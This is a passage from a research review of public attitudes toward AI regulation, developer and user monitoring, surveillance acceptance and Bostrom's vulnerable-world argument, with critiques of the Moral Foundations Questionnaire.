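Consequence insensitivity doesn't show that a view began as an intuition, either. Many people would reject torture whatever it achieved, and some reached that position after long thought. Ramezani (2026) notes that earlier studies traced moralization both to moral emotions and to reasoning about harms and benefits. An illustrator might oppose AI art after working out what it does to artists' incomes, then come to regard the question as settled. Oldemburgo de Mello grants in an essay that an absolute moral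 objection to AI could be reasonable, and asks whether it is.

The practical reasons opponents give may be rationalizations, or they may be real reasons that people hold alongside a moral one. Researchers could test this by persuading opponents that a particular practical problem no longer exists and seeing whether their opposition falls. If it doesn't fall at all, that problem probably contributed little to their opposition.

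Experiments on related technologies suggest that practical arguments can make people see an issue less as a matter of right and wrong. In *Moral Frames Are Persuasive and Moralize Attitudes*, 4,756 American adults took part in three experiments on messages about crime-surveillance technology or hiring algorithms. All the persuasive messages opposed the technology, on either moral or nonmoral grounds. Both kinds persuaded people, but the moral messages made people see the issue more as a moral one, while the nonmoral messages had the opposite effect. Because no message defended the technology, the experiments don't show whether practical arguments could win over someone who already thinks the technology is wrong.

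### Why some uses seem worse than others

A general moral sentiment can't explain why the same people accept some uses of AI and reject others. Eriksson, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) studied these differences across 100 applications in *Public Acceptance of Various Ways to Use and Treat AI*, with a sample of 589 American adults (given as 587 in one passage).

Each participant saw 12 applications. For each one, they ticked whether it was risky, beneficial, dishonest or unnatural and whether it reduced accountability, then rated how acceptable it was from 1 to 7. Letting an AI decide whether to launch nuclear weapons had the lowest average rating (1.31), and thanking an AI assistant had the highest (6.01).

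The researchers predicted each application's average rating from a model fitted to the other 99. Risk and benefit alone explained 69.6% of the variance in these averages, and adding dishonesty, unnaturalness and reduced accountability raised this to 91.4%.

**The 91.4% refers to variance between applications rather than between people.** Suppose half of the participants rate an application 1 and the other half rate it 7. A model that predicts an average of 4 is right about the application but three points off for every participant. In the study, differences between applications accounted for only 36.7% of the variance in individual ratings. Even a perfect model of the averages would leave the other 63.3% unexplained, including the disagreement between people. The 91.4% therefore isn't comparable to the 46% of variance in support for slowing AI that trust, perceived risk and other characteristics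 explained, because that was variance between people.

Some of the 91.4% may also come from the order of the questions. Participants who disliked an application could tick every bad quality and then rate it unacceptable. As a check, the researchers averaged the quality ratings of people who accepted an application with those of people who rejected it, giving both groups equal weight, and the variance explained fell to 46.6%. That is probably too low, since very few people accept some of the worst applications and averages from such small groups are unreliable. The true figure probably lies between the two.

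In the same check, people who accepted an application and people who rejected it largely agreed on which applications were riskier (a correlation of 0.69), but hardly at all on which created more benefit (0.20). Opponents of a particular use may often see the same dangers as its supporters but not the same benefits.

A rule could address some of these qualities but not others. Reduced accountability lowered acceptance most clearly for uses by organisations. If the share of people who thought such a use reduced accountability rose by 50 percentage points, its predicted rating would fall by about half a point. The same rise for unnaturalness would lower it by 1.3 points. A licence that named a responsible person might satisfy someone who worries about accountability, but it wouldn't help someone who thinks the application is unnatural. Eriksson and colleagues asked whether uses were acceptable,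 not whether the government should control them, so this remains a guess.

### Reasons in people's own words

In *Diverse Perspectives on AI*, Mun, Au Yeong and colleagues (2025) came closer to a question about policy by asking 197 people whether particular AI systems "should be developed". One group considered five professional roles for AI, such as lawyer, primary-school teacher and telemarketer, and the other five personal health tools, from medical advice to suggestions for healthier food. Participants explained each answer in writing and named a condition that would reverse it.

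OpenAI's o1-mini, a language model, labeled these texts by type of reasoning and by the moral foundations they expressed. Cost-benefit reasoning refers to outcomes, such as saving time. Rule-based reasoning treats the act itself as right or wrong, as in the view that only a human should teach young children. The researchers compared the model's labels with people's labels for 100 examples. Agreement was nearly perfect for both types of reasoning and for authority, substantial for purity and only moderate for care and fairness. The researchers dropped loyalty because it appeared so rarely.

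Rule-based reasoning was more common when participants thought a system should not be developed. This fits the idea that opposition to AI is more often a matter of principle than support is. It is harder to reconcile with the finding that moralizers mostly give practical reasons, but both could be true if principled reasons are uncommon in general and only more common among opponents than among supporters. If people do present moral objections as practical ones, coding their texts will miss many moral objections.

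The moral foundations in a text are also different from the writer's foundation scores. Someone explaining a view of an AI lawyer may mention fairness because the subject is law, without caring about fairness more than other people do. The study shows which concerns people express about a system, but a researcher would need the questionnaire to learn whether those concerns distinguish opponents from supporters.

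Asking people what condition would reverse each answer is a useful alternative to the standard test of consequence insensitivity, which asks whether they agree that nothing would change their minds. An opponent who writes "if a teacher supervised it" has described a safeguard that a rule could require. Opposition is more likely to reflect moral conviction when the person can't think of any such condition.

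### How far an objection to killer robots reaches

If moral opposition to AI is one general sentiment, people who strongly object to one military use on moral grounds should also tend to oppose others. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) tested this on 9,000 people in China, Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Spain, Taiwan, Britain and the United States. The polling company Ipsos collected the answers in January 2026.

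Respondents rated their support for six uses of military AI, three of which involved lethal force. Within each set of three, the AI either advised a human, acted only with a human's involvement or acted alone. The survey also measured principled opposition to lethal autonomy, the view that it is morally unacceptable for machines to make life-and-death decisions without human control.

Support was lower for lethal uses and fell as the AI gained autonomy. Fully autonomous lethal force had the least support in all nine countries. Principled opposition was associated with lower support for that use, but not broadly with support across the six uses combined. Many people who say a machine must never decide to kill seem to have no general objection to armies using AI.

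The best predictor of support across the six uses was a belief that AI is beneficial, followed by a hawkish view of foreign policy. Surprisingly, people who saw more risk in AI were slightly more favourable to its military use. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that some of them may see military use as a dangerous necessity.

These results count somewhat against a general moral sentiment. Favourable or unfavourable views of AI as a whole carried over from one use to another, while the moral rule stayed largely confined to the case it was about. The single factor in the American surveys could likewise reflect a good deal of general liking or disliking of AI. The comparison isn't exact, though, because the military study asked about one specific principle and its model also included perceived benefits. If opponents' principles lead them to see less benefit in AI, holding perceived benefits fixed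 would hide part of those principles' influence.

### From "this is wrong" to "the state should control it"

People think many things are wrong, such as breaking a promise to a friend, without wanting officials to deal with them. Someone who objects to AI on moral grounds needs several further beliefs to support licensing or monitoring. For each belief, the table gives an example of someone who opposes AI but lacks that belief.

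| Further belief | An opponent of AI who lacks it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| The rule would reach the thing that is wrong | Objects to AI companions, which a licence for future training runs would not remove | None found |
| The law should deal with this wrong | Thinks an AI-written condolence letter is wrong, but none of the state's business | None found; Mun and colleagues asked what should be developed, not what the law should forbid |
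| Controlled permission is acceptable | Wants a ban, because officials should not license a wrong | Indirect, from polls that offer a ban and a milder rule |
| Officials would use the power well | Expects regulators to serve the companies | Trust in government predicts some policy views, but nobody has tested it together with moral conviction |
| The rule is not itself wrong | Thinks identity checks on AI users violate privacy | None found |

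The third belief is a particular problem for compute licensing, because a licence permits the activity it regulates. Someone who thinks animal experiments are wrong in themselves won't be content with licensed laboratories, and someone who thinks it wrong to build a superintelligence has the same reason to reject a licence to train one. People whose opposition doesn't depend on consequences should therefore favour bans, while people who mainly fear accidents should find licences attractive. Moral conviction could even reduce support for a licence if a ban is also on offer.

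In the AI Policy Institute's June 2026 survey, 21% still chose a temporary ban over mandatory safety standards, which gives a rough idea of how many people might reject such a compromise. This group could include both people with a moral conviction against AI and people who think the risk is too high for standards to control.

A licensing authority might lose the support of people who oppose AI on moral grounds as soon as it approved something. In Hidden Brain's *Moral Combat*, Skitka says that many people accepted a Supreme Court ruling even if they disagreed with it, but those with strong moral convictions judged the court more trustworthy and fair if they liked the decision, and less legitimate if they didn't. If people react to an AI regulator the same way, those who welcomed it on moral grounds may call it corrupt after it first approves a large training run. Surveys taken before the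 agency exists would not detect this loss of support.

Commentators often skip the steps between distrust of AI and support for rules. Brookings' *Why people mistrust AI advancements* suggests that low trust in AI could produce anxiety, and that this anxiety could create pressure for hasty or overly restrictive regulation. That may happen, but the experiment it describes concerned trust in AI, not demand for rules. In the 2021 survey by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues, conservatives were warier of AI than liberals but less supportive of government regulation, which is a reason to doubt that distrust leads to demand for rules.

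To test whether moral conviction against AI leads to support for rules, a survey would have to measure moral conviction about a particular use of AI, perceived risk and trust in the regulator, then ask the same people whether they support a ban, a compute licence and identity checks. It should also ask whether they see the policy itself as a moral matter, because someone with no moral objection to AI can still believe it is wrong for a company to risk other people's lives without asking them.

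### Opposing AI and distrusting the state

An illustrator might believe that AI art exploits artists and is wrong however good the pictures are, but also that federal agencies end up protecting the industries they oversee. If a pollster asks whether the government should regulate AI, she may well say no, as would an enthusiast who wants AI companies left alone. Her answer would weaken the correlation between moral conviction and support for regulation in a study, even though her conviction is strong.

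Her answers to more specific questions might differ. She could support a ban, because it leaves officials fewer decisions to make than a licence does. She could also support a right for artists to sue, because she could use it without waiting for an agency. She would probably oppose identity checks on AI users, since they would give a government she distrusts more information about ordinary people. She might accept inspections of AI companies if someone other than the government carried them out.

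She can also act without the state, by refusing to use AI and urging others to do the same. *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that hostile public opinion could slow AI more than even very strict regulation, partly by affecting the talent and money available to developers. The grading task offers some support for the first step in that argument, because people who moralized AI used it less. But a boycott by a minority of customers is unlikely to stop a training run that investors have already paid for.

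## Who accepts surveillance, and of whom

Someone who distrusts the government may reject identity checks on AI users but accept inspections of AI companies. It is hard to tell how many people think this way, because most research on surveillance is about watching individuals. Within a country, people's attitudes to the institution doing the watching tend to best predict whether they accept it. Broad dispositions, such as authoritarianism or concern about privacy, predict acceptance less well than one might expect.

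### Authoritarianism and police surveillance

In *Understanding Attitudes Toward Police Surveillance*, Conrey and Haney (2024) surveyed 131 American psychology students in late 2021 and, in July 2022, 299 American adults from an online panel balanced by age, sex and ethnicity. Participants rated ten police practices from 1 (totally unacceptable) to 5 (totally acceptable).

Participants also completed two measures of authoritarianism, the tendency to obey established authority, follow convention and favour punishing those who deviate. A six-statement scale measured right-wing authoritarianism in general, including views on religion and premarital sex. A 23-statement scale measured legal authoritarianism, which covers trust in the police and courts and the belief that the accused have too many rights. One statement is about whether it is better to free several guilty people than to imprison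 one innocent person.

The table gives standardized coefficients from models that also included age, gender, ethnicity and education.

| Predictor of accepting police surveillance | Students | Online adults |
|---|---|---|
| Legal authoritarianism | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| Acceptance of private-sector surveillance | 0.44 | 0.23 |
| Use of consumer technology that collects data | 0.12 | 0.21 |
| Fear of crime | 0.10 | 0.08 |
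| Right-wing authoritarianism | −0.01 | 0.06 |
| Political leaning (higher means more conservative) | −0.08 | −0.12 |

The estimates for legal authoritarianism and acceptance of private-sector surveillance were clearly different from zero in both groups, as was the estimate for technology use in the online group. Sampling error could explain the other estimates, though the one for political leaning in the online group came close to being clearly different from zero.

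The first five predictors explained about 45% of the variance in each group. Part of that comes from overlap between the questions. People who trust the police and worry little about suspects' rights have largely revealed their view of police drones already, and acceptance of private-sector surveillance is itself an attitude to surveillance. The 45% therefore reflects both how consistent people's opinions are and how far dispositions shape them.

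Right-wing authoritarianism may still be related to views on police surveillance even though its coefficient is close to zero, because the model compares people with the same level of legal authoritarianism. Conrey and Haney think the legal scale captured the relevant part of the broader trait. The rest of that trait includes attitudes such as disapproval of premarital sex, which people can hold without wanting the police to track their phones.

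Ratings also depended heavily on the practice. Online adults gave public security cameras an average of 4.20, facial recognition on camera footage 3.24, and cell-site simulators, which imitate a phone mast to locate or intercept phones, 2.59. The gap between cameras and cell-site simulators is 1.61 points, while one extra standard deviation of legal authoritarianism raises a person's predicted average rating by only 0.44 points. Comparing the two extremes exaggerates the effect of practice, but ratings still vary too much to treat "police surveillance" as one thing.

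### Trust in the watcher

Trust looks like an even stronger predictor in Kao and Sapp (2022), *The effect of cultural values and institutional trust on public perceptions*. In autumn 2019 they surveyed 2,202 American adults about "network surveillance", in which government agencies monitor people's communications or movements. Each person read about one randomly chosen purpose. Average support out of 10 was 4.95 for local policing, 3.94 for public health and 5.02 for homeland security.

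The descriptions differed in what agencies monitored as well as in purpose. In the public-health version, agencies read texts and posts in which people mention feeling unwell, while in the homeland-security version they tracked boats. Most respondents send texts and few own boats, so the one-point gap may reflect who would be monitored.

Trust correlated with support at 0.83 to 0.87, depending on the purpose, which is unusually high for opinion research and probably due to the wording. One trust statement was that the respondent trusts government agencies "to use surveillance system to improve" policing, public health or security, and few people who oppose the system would agree with that. The result shows that people who trust a surveillance system support it, but not how much general trust in government contributes.

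*Disentangling the relation among trust, efficacy and privacy management* (Liu, Skoric and Li, 2023) separated these two kinds of trust in a representative survey about pandemic surveillance in Hong Kong in early 2021. Political trust raised support indirectly. People who trusted political institutions were more likely to believe that the authorities would handle personal data properly, and people who believed this were more likely to support the surveillance. A government that people trust in general could therefore still lose support for a surveillance system after a data leak.

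### Why privacy concern predicts so little

People who worry more about privacy might be expected to accept less surveillance, but the evidence for this is weak. Liu, Lee and Yao, in *Acceptance and self-protection in government, commercial, and interpersonal surveillance contexts*, asked 356 US internet users whether they accepted the collection of seven kinds of information, such as their location and phone number. On a scale from 1 to 5, average acceptance was 2.41 for monitoring by government agencies, 2.49 for monitoring by companies and 2.00 for monitoring by other individuals, all below the midpoint. The difference between government and companies was too small to distinguish from zero.

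Privacy concern had a coefficient of −0.06 for government surveillance, which was also indistinguishable from zero, but the relationship differed by political orientation. Based on a rough calculation from the published interaction, the coefficient was about −0.19 for someone one standard deviation more conservative than average and about 0.09 for someone equally far to the liberal side. Conservatives who worried more about privacy objected more to government surveillance, while among liberals the worry made little difference.

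Conservatives in this survey were also less accepting of surveillance overall, though Liu, Lee and Yao cite a 2018 survey with the opposite result. They suggest that conservatives may have resisted surveillance because a Democratic administration was in office.

Perceived control predicted acceptance much better. People who believed they could control who sees their data were more accepting of government surveillance (coefficient 0.39). They may feel they have less to lose because they expect to keep anything sensitive out of reach. In Hong Kong, by contrast, people who were more confident of managing their own data were less supportive of surveillance. The Hong Kong researchers treat such confidence as a wish for personal control, which surveillance takes away. Believing they can control their data could make people more or less accepting of surveillance, depending on whether they think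 they can escape it.

Kao and Sapp found that people who expected network surveillance to threaten privacy, restrict freedom and increase identity theft were more supportive of it, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.33. Kao and Sapp suggest that these worries are practical and don't conflict with people's values. It seems at least as likely that some respondents tended to agree with survey statements regardless of content, which would raise scores for both worry and support.

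*What determines the acceptance of government surveillance?* (Nam, 2019) used the Pew Research Center's privacy panel to predict whether Americans found government monitoring of communications acceptable. Concern about surveillance, perceived transparency, a perceived need for regulation and political ideology all predicted their answers, but many measures of more general worry about information privacy did not. A person may, for example, intensely dislike targeted advertising without having a strong view of intelligence agencies.

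### Liberty and moral foundations

No published study appears to use scores on the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, or on a dedicated liberty scale, to predict acceptance of AI-assisted surveillance. The individualism scale in Kao and Sapp's survey is a partial substitute, because it includes the statement that the government "interferes far too much in our everyday lives", which is close to what researchers mean by liberty.

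Individualism was almost unrelated to support for surveillance in policing (a correlation of 0.03) and homeland security (−0.02), and its correlation with support in public health was weakly positive (0.19). Collectivism, measured by asking people whether, for example, the government should limit choices for the good of society, correlated with support at 0.25 to 0.52. On the face of it, support for surveillance has more to do with wanting a more active government than with resenting government interference.

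That conclusion would be premature. People's scores on individualism and collectivism should have a strong negative correlation, but they were nearly independent, with correlations of 0.03 to 0.11. Again, some respondents may have agreed with most statements regardless of content. This would hide a negative relationship between liberty and support, and inflate the positive relationship between collectivism and support. A fair test would need statements worded in both directions.

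Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues (2022), in *Moral relevance varies due to inter-individual and intra-individual differences*, did include moral foundations, among them liberty, but they asked how relevant each foundation was to a participant's attitude to a technology, not how much the participant cared about that foundation in general. The outcome was "moral relevance", a measure of moral conviction, rather than support for the technology.

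Their main result is still relevant to surveillance. Participants judged six technologies, including a plane that photographs a whole city every second so that police can trace suspects back in time, and government-issued "citizen scores". In the first study, with 376 Americans, differences between the technologies accounted for about 6% of the variance in how morally relevant people judged them to be. About 34% came from some people moralizing all the technologies more than others did. The largest share, about 41%, came from people differing in which technologies they moralized. For example, one person saw a moral issue in the police plane but not in a hiring algorithm, while another saw the reverse.

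If moral reactions are this specific, a person's view of street cameras does not reliably predict their view of inspectors in a data centre. The finding also makes it less likely that a single trait, such as love of liberty, explains both views.

### How threat and authoritarianism may combine

Researchers have linked both authoritarianism and perceived threat to support for surveillance, mostly in the context of terrorism. Two competing accounts of how these factors combine differ on who would change their minds after an attack.

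Under the activation account, which the political scientists Stanley Feldman and Karen Stenner proposed in 1997, threat brings out an authoritarian predisposition that otherwise has little effect. Authoritarians become much more supportive of control, while everyone else changes little. Under the convergence account, authoritarians already favour strict measures when there is little threat, so threat mainly increases support among everyone else. Marc Hetherington and Elizabeth Suhay reported evidence for this second account in 2011. They found that Americans low in authoritarianism who felt gravely threatened by terrorism became more willing to restrict civil liberties, while those high in authoritarianism changed little.

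Suppose that half the population is high in authoritarianism, and that in quiet times 50% of this half and 30% of the other half accept a surveillance law. These invented figures show what could happen after an attack:

| Acceptance | High authoritarianism | Low authoritarianism | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet times | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| After an attack, if activation is right | 70% | 30% | 50% |
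| After an attack, if convergence is right | 50% | 50% | 50% |

A poll of the whole population would show the same ten-point rise in both cases. Under activation the country would be more divided, and under convergence people who normally defend civil liberties would have stopped doing so.

Both pairs of researchers could be right, but about different threats. Feldman and Stenner focused mainly on threats to a society's unity and shared norms, while Hetherington and Suhay focused mainly on threats to people's safety. If both are right, alarm about AI corrupting public morals would widen the gap between authoritarians and others, and alarm about an AI-designed virus would narrow it. Neither pair studied AI, so this is an extrapolation.

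The evidence that threat affects support for surveillance is mixed. In polls reproduced in Davis's *Negative Liberty*, the share of Americans who supported more government surveillance of citizens to reduce terrorism rose from 38% in April 1995 to 47% in July 1996. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the rise, but the polls don't show that fear caused it. Conrey and Haney cite later research in which Americans who felt more threatened by terrorism were less opposed to government surveillance.

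Fear of ordinary crime seems to work differently from fear of terrorism. It barely predicted acceptance of police surveillance in either of Conrey and Haney's groups, and they cite a German experiment in which changing the crime rate in imaginary scenarios made no clear difference. They suggest that people see counter-terrorism surveillance as a way to prevent attacks, but street cameras as a way to solve past crimes. Conrey and Haney's models didn't include an interaction between fear and authoritarianism, so the results don't distinguish between activation and convergence.

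Threat can also reduce support. In Hong Kong, feeling more threatened by COVID-19 was directly associated with more support for surveillance, but also with less trust that the authorities would protect people's data, which lowered support. A frightening event may make people want action while also making them doubt that the government is competent to take it.

### Suspects, protesters and leaders

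Acceptance of surveillance depends heavily on the target. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of public attitudes, describes a 2024 American study by Boudreaux and colleagues on tracking people through their mobile phones. Almost 70% of respondents supported tracking someone who appears likely to commit a crime. Support was below 50% in every other case, and more respondents opposed than supported tracking people at protests, public events and polling places.

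A majority thus supported using the same technology against a suspect but not against a crowd. A concern for proportionality could explain this, because a suspect seems to have done something to justify attention. Self-interest could also explain it, because most people expect to vote but don't expect to be suspects. In *Self-interest and data protection drive the adoption and moral acceptability*, Kodapanakkal, Brandt and colleagues ran a conjoint experiment with 979 people on the same six kinds of technology and found that self-interest affected even judgements of moral acceptability.

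Political sympathy with the target probably matters too. The review also describes a 2020 American survey by Brewer and colleagues, in which people who watched more crime media were more supportive of police use of facial recognition. Watching Fox News predicted support for using it to monitor protests, but there was little evidence that following the news in general predicted attitudes to the technology.

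People split more evenly when asked about "surveillance" with no target named. In *Facial Recognition* (2020), 31% of US participants supported government surveillance, 37% opposed it and about a third neither supported nor opposed it. Respondents had to decide for themselves who the target was, and someone thinking of terrorists would answer differently from someone thinking of their own phone. A majority (54%) believed the US government had misused domestic surveillance.

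These surveys are from 2024 or earlier. No large survey from 2025 or 2026 appears to relate people's values to their acceptance of facial recognition or AI-assisted mass surveillance, so it isn't known whether the AI incidents of 2026 changed these patterns.

The privacy panel that Nam analysed allows a rare comparison between surveillance of ordinary people and of the powerful. Pew's 2015 report, *Americans' Privacy Strategies Post-Snowden*, found that 60% of respondents thought it acceptable for the government to monitor American leaders' communications, while 57% thought it unacceptable to monitor those of American citizens. Many respondents must have given both answers. This is some evidence that people will accept surveillance of the powerful that they would reject for themselves, though respondents may also have seen leaders as more useful targets for intelligence agencies.

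### From street cameras to data centres

No survey appears to have asked the same people about population surveillance, developer monitoring and user monitoring. Conrey and Haney come closest, having asked participants to rate both police and private-sector surveillance. Those who accepted one tended to accept the other, which suggests a general tolerance of surveillance that might extend to AI companies.

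But the private-sector questions still asked about surveillance of individuals, though by different watchers. Online adults were comfortable with parents and householders filming childcare and cleaning workers (an average of 4.31) and uncomfortable with employers installing monitoring software on remote workers' computers (2.68). None of the questions asked about officials watching a company. Someone may accept a nanny camera because the parent is in charge, and for the same reason could object to inspectors watching the head of an AI laboratory.

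Trust in government is the clearest reason to doubt that findings about surveillance of the public carry over to monitoring of AI developers. In Hong Kong, people who trusted the government more also tended to support pandemic surveillance more. In *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, by contrast, people who trusted governments more were on average less keen to slow AI down, though slowing AI is not the same as monitoring developers. Still, people may want companies inspected mainly because they distrust them, and those who distrust companies often distrust officials too.

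The other predictors could also behave differently:

- **Legal authoritarianism** combines trust in the police with severity towards offenders. An AI regulator isn't the police, and people who want harsh treatment of burglars may see a company as a respectable employer. It should predict support for developer monitoring less well than support for police cameras.
- **Privacy concern** should matter little if inspectors check chips and training records. It would matter more if they could read the conversations that users have with a model.
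- **Attachment to liberty** gives a reason to reject both measures if the state seems the main threat to freedom. If AI companies seem the greater threat, it gives a reason to reject the cameras and welcome the inspectors.
- **Perceived threat** may carry over best, provided that people fear AI itself. Fear of burglary gives nobody a reason to inspect a data centre.

Even monitoring AI developers can mean monitoring individuals. Some proposals for international agreements would monitor where AI researchers work. Inspectors might also interview staff or read their messages. Respondents who approve of monitoring "AI companies" may be picturing data centers, and may be less willing to let inspectors read an engineer's email.

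Public support for user monitoring is the hardest to predict because the term covers very different policies. A bank-style identity check on someone renting ten thousand chips affects a large business, while scanning everyone's chatbot conversations is almost population surveillance. Respondents would probably see the identity check as a rule for the powerful and the scanning as a rule for themselves.

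A survey could separate these influences by keeping the intrusion the same and changing only the target. Every respondent would judge a law that lets officials read computer activity logs without notice, as applied to AI developers, businesses that rent chips and people who use chatbots, in random order. If a general tolerance of surveillance determines the answers, the ranking of respondents from most to least accepting will stay roughly the same for each target. If the target's power matters more to some people than to others, those who distrust large companies should show a larger drop in acceptance from developers to chatbot users.

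### Bostrom's case for watching everyone

The philosopher Nick Bostrom's argument in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the hardest case for anyone who accepts developer monitoring but rejects population surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most of those drawn so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that discovers it.

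Bostrom's best-known example is "easy nukes". Nuclear weapons need enriched uranium or plutonium, which few organisations can make. He asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the same energy with glass, metal and an electric current. Among billions of people, a few would have wanted to destroy a city, and the police could not have searched every home to stop them.

Nick Bostrom hypothesises that, if research continues, new technology will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the semi-anarchic default condition. In that condition, states have limited ability to prevent crimes, no body can reliably solve global problems, and people's motives vary so widely that some would act destructively. One way out is extremely effective preventive policing, which he illustrates with a "freedom tag", a device with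 cameras and microphones that everyone would wear at all times. AI would interpret the recordings and alert human officers to suspicious behaviour.

Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, and he doesn't recommend building this system. He thinks the hypothesis, if true, is a reason for such powers, but that other reasons could outweigh it. He also discusses the danger that a tyranny would use the powers. The argument for using them needs five premises. No survey appears to have tested the argument on the public, so the intuitions in the table are inferred from moral foundations theory and the surveillance research.

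| Premise | Intuition it engages | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
| Research will eventually let small groups cause devastation | Care, through fear of mass death | Nobody has found such a technology, and its probability is a guess |
| Some people would use it | Suspicion of dangerous outsiders | People with the will may lack the skill or patience |
| Controlling materials or equipment would not be enough | Distrust of partial protection | Most dangerous technologies have had scarce ingredients |
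| Watching nearly everyone would stop them in time | Trust in authority | False alarms would swamp the officers |
| Safety is worth the lost freedom and the risk of abuse | Care against liberty | Permanent tyranny could be as bad as the disaster |

One objection to the fourth premise is that almost everyone the AI flagged would be innocent. Suppose 800 of the world's 8 billion people are preparing an attack, and the AI catches 99% of them and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else in a year. It would then flag 792 attackers and about 8 million innocent people, so about one flagged person in 10,000 would be an attacker. Officers could dismiss most false alarms by looking at the recordings, but they would have to look into the lives of 8 million innocent people to do so. Better software would flag fewer innocent people, so this objection weakens as AI improves.

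The objection to the fifth premise gets stronger as surveillance improves. A system able to detect every plot could also detect every attempt to organise an opposition. Suppose the chance of devastation this century is 10% and total surveillance would reduce it by five percentage points. If the system also created a 6% chance of a permanent tyranny as bad as the devastation, building it would make the future worse. Nobody knows the real numbers, but a person can accept Bostrom's whole description of the danger and still reject the tags for this reason, without giving liberty any special moral status.

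Others would reject the tags regardless of the numbers. They think recording someone who has done nothing suspicious wrongs that person, and that a benefit to the world doesn't cancel the wrong. The research on phone tracking suggests that many people make a similar distinction between suspects and everyone else. Bostrom's argument challenges that distinction, because in his example nobody can identify the suspects until it is too late.

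The third premise determines how far the argument applies to AI governance. As long as the most dangerous models need thousands of specialised chips, officials can watch the chips and leave the public alone, as they do with uranium. If people could train or run such models on 16 chips, officials would have to watch many more customers. If a home computer were enough, monitoring developers would miss most of the danger, and Bostrom's argument would apply almost in full. Whether someone can consistently welcome inspectors and reject the tags therefore depends partly on how much computing power a dangerous model needs, a technical fact that may change.

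Public reaction would depend on when people heard the argument. In quiet times, most would probably dismiss the idea of making everyone wear a camera around their neck. After an attack with a home-made weapon, the activation account predicts that mainly authoritarians would change their minds, while the convergence account predicts that many people who now oppose street cameras would too.

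## Whether moral foundations explain policy views or only accompany them

Moral foundations may help produce people's views on compute licences and Bostrom's freedom tags, or they may only accompany those views. A liberal who scores high on care and wants AI companies regulated may have picked up both attitudes from the same friends, newspapers and party. Her care score would then help a pollster guess her opinion, but an argument about preventing suffering might not change it.

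Haidt (2016), in *The politics of disgust animated for the age of Trump*, makes a stronger claim for the theory. He writes that purity scores powerfully predict attitudes on many political issues, even among people who place themselves at the same point between left and right. He gives no figures there. For foundations to explain policy views, four things would have to be true:

1. The questionnaire measures distinct moral concerns.
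2. Those concerns are fairly stable and come before a person's politics.
3. They predict policy views better than ideology, religion and perceived risk do without them.
4. Changing the moral argument for a policy changes opinions of it, especially among people who hold the concern in question.

Researchers have tested parts of this claim on other political issues, with mixed results, but apparently not on compute licensing.

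### How many concerns the questionnaire measures

Factor analysis identifies groups of questions that people tend to answer alike. If the questionnaire measures five foundations, its 30 questions should form five groups. Zakharin and Bates found that they fit this pattern poorly. So did Bidwell (2020) in *Murky Morality*, a master's thesis on 1,261 people who took the questionnaire through a Facebook application. Bidwell set a minimum fit in advance, and the five-foundation model did not meet it. Liberals and conservatives still differed in the predicted directions, so a questionnaire can separate political groups without measuring five separate foundations.

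Norwegian data suggest why the five groups are hard to find. *Steering LLMs' Responses Towards Moral Foundations on the Norwegian MFQ-30* (Andersen and Dichas, 2026) uses answers that other researchers collected from 1,282 members of a web panel in September 2021. Loyalty, authority and purity correlated with each other at 0.64 to 0.67, and care correlated with fairness at 0.61. Correlations between the two sets were only 0.08 to 0.37.

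Random error in people's answers weakens correlations, so the true overlap is probably larger. The usual correction divides a correlation by the square root of the two scales' reliabilities, which were 0.71 for loyalty and 0.68 for authority:

0.67 / √(0.71 × 0.68) ≈ 0.96.

The same correction gives 0.90 to 0.97 for the other pairs within each set. These figures may be too high, because this measure of reliability tends to be too low for scales that cover varied topics. But the Norwegians' answers still look much more like two concerns than five.

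This would make a study of AI policy harder to interpret. If authority scores predicted support for a licence, it would be hard to rule out loyalty or purity as the real reason. Given the uncorrected Norwegian correlations, estimating the separate effect of loyalty would take about twice as many respondents as it would if the three binding foundations were unrelated.

Defenders of the theory can reply that it never required the foundations to be unrelated. Graham and colleagues grouped loyalty, authority and purity together from the start, and concerns that usually go together can still have different effects. Haidt also blames part of the problem on the questions about what is "relevant" to right and wrong. In a nationally representative American sample, answers to all the relevance questions had an internal consistency of 0.89, which is too high for questions about five different concerns.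 The figure for the agree-or-disagree statements was 0.70. Some people seem to rate everything as relevant, and Haidt wrote that he and his colleagues were phasing out the relevance questions.

Purity is the most disputed foundation. Gray, DiMaggio and colleagues reviewed the literature in *The Problem of Purity in Moral Psychology* and found at least nine understandings of the term. If purity can mean chastity, disgust or piety, a correlation between purity scores and support for a superintelligence ban wouldn't show which of these mattered. In *Clarifying Measurement Issues With the Purity Subscale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire*, Crone and Laham (2023) examined four samples totaling 8,005 participants and found that a single source caused the faults in comparisons between Christians and nonreligious people. That source is probably the question about God's approval.

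That kind of fault is fixable, but Gray and colleagues object that researchers haven't agreed on what they are trying to measure. In *Puritanism needs purity, and moral psychology needs pluralism*, Graham, Atari and colleagues (2023) defend purity as a separate concern. They argue that reducing all morality to harm or fairness doesn't fit the evidence on why people moralize self-control.

### Stated principles and concrete judgements

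Even a well-built questionnaire might not capture people's moral intuitions. Under moral foundations theory, people make moral judgements by intuition and have little access to the process, yet they have to describe it when they answer the questionnaire. Blumenau and Lauderdale (2025), in *Liberals and Conservatives Rely on Very Similar Sets of Foundations*, compared people's stated principles with their reactions to particular acts. They showed 1,598 people in Britain and 2,375 in the United States pairs of short scenes, each depicting a violation of one foundation, and asked which was worse. Another 2,321 Americans compared items from the standard questionnaire in the same way.

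| What people compared | Correlation between left and right |
|---|---|
| Scenes, Britain | 0.94 |
| Scenes, United States | 0.91 |
| Questionnaire items, United States | 0.37 |

Strong liberals and strong conservatives in the United States agreed closely on which scenes were worse (a correlation of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on which considerations in the questionnaire mattered more (0.05, though this estimate is very uncertain). Liberals who said purity has little to do with morality still condemned degrading acts when they read about them. Blumenau and Lauderdale conclude that much of the familiar difference between liberals and conservatives lies in how they talk about morality.

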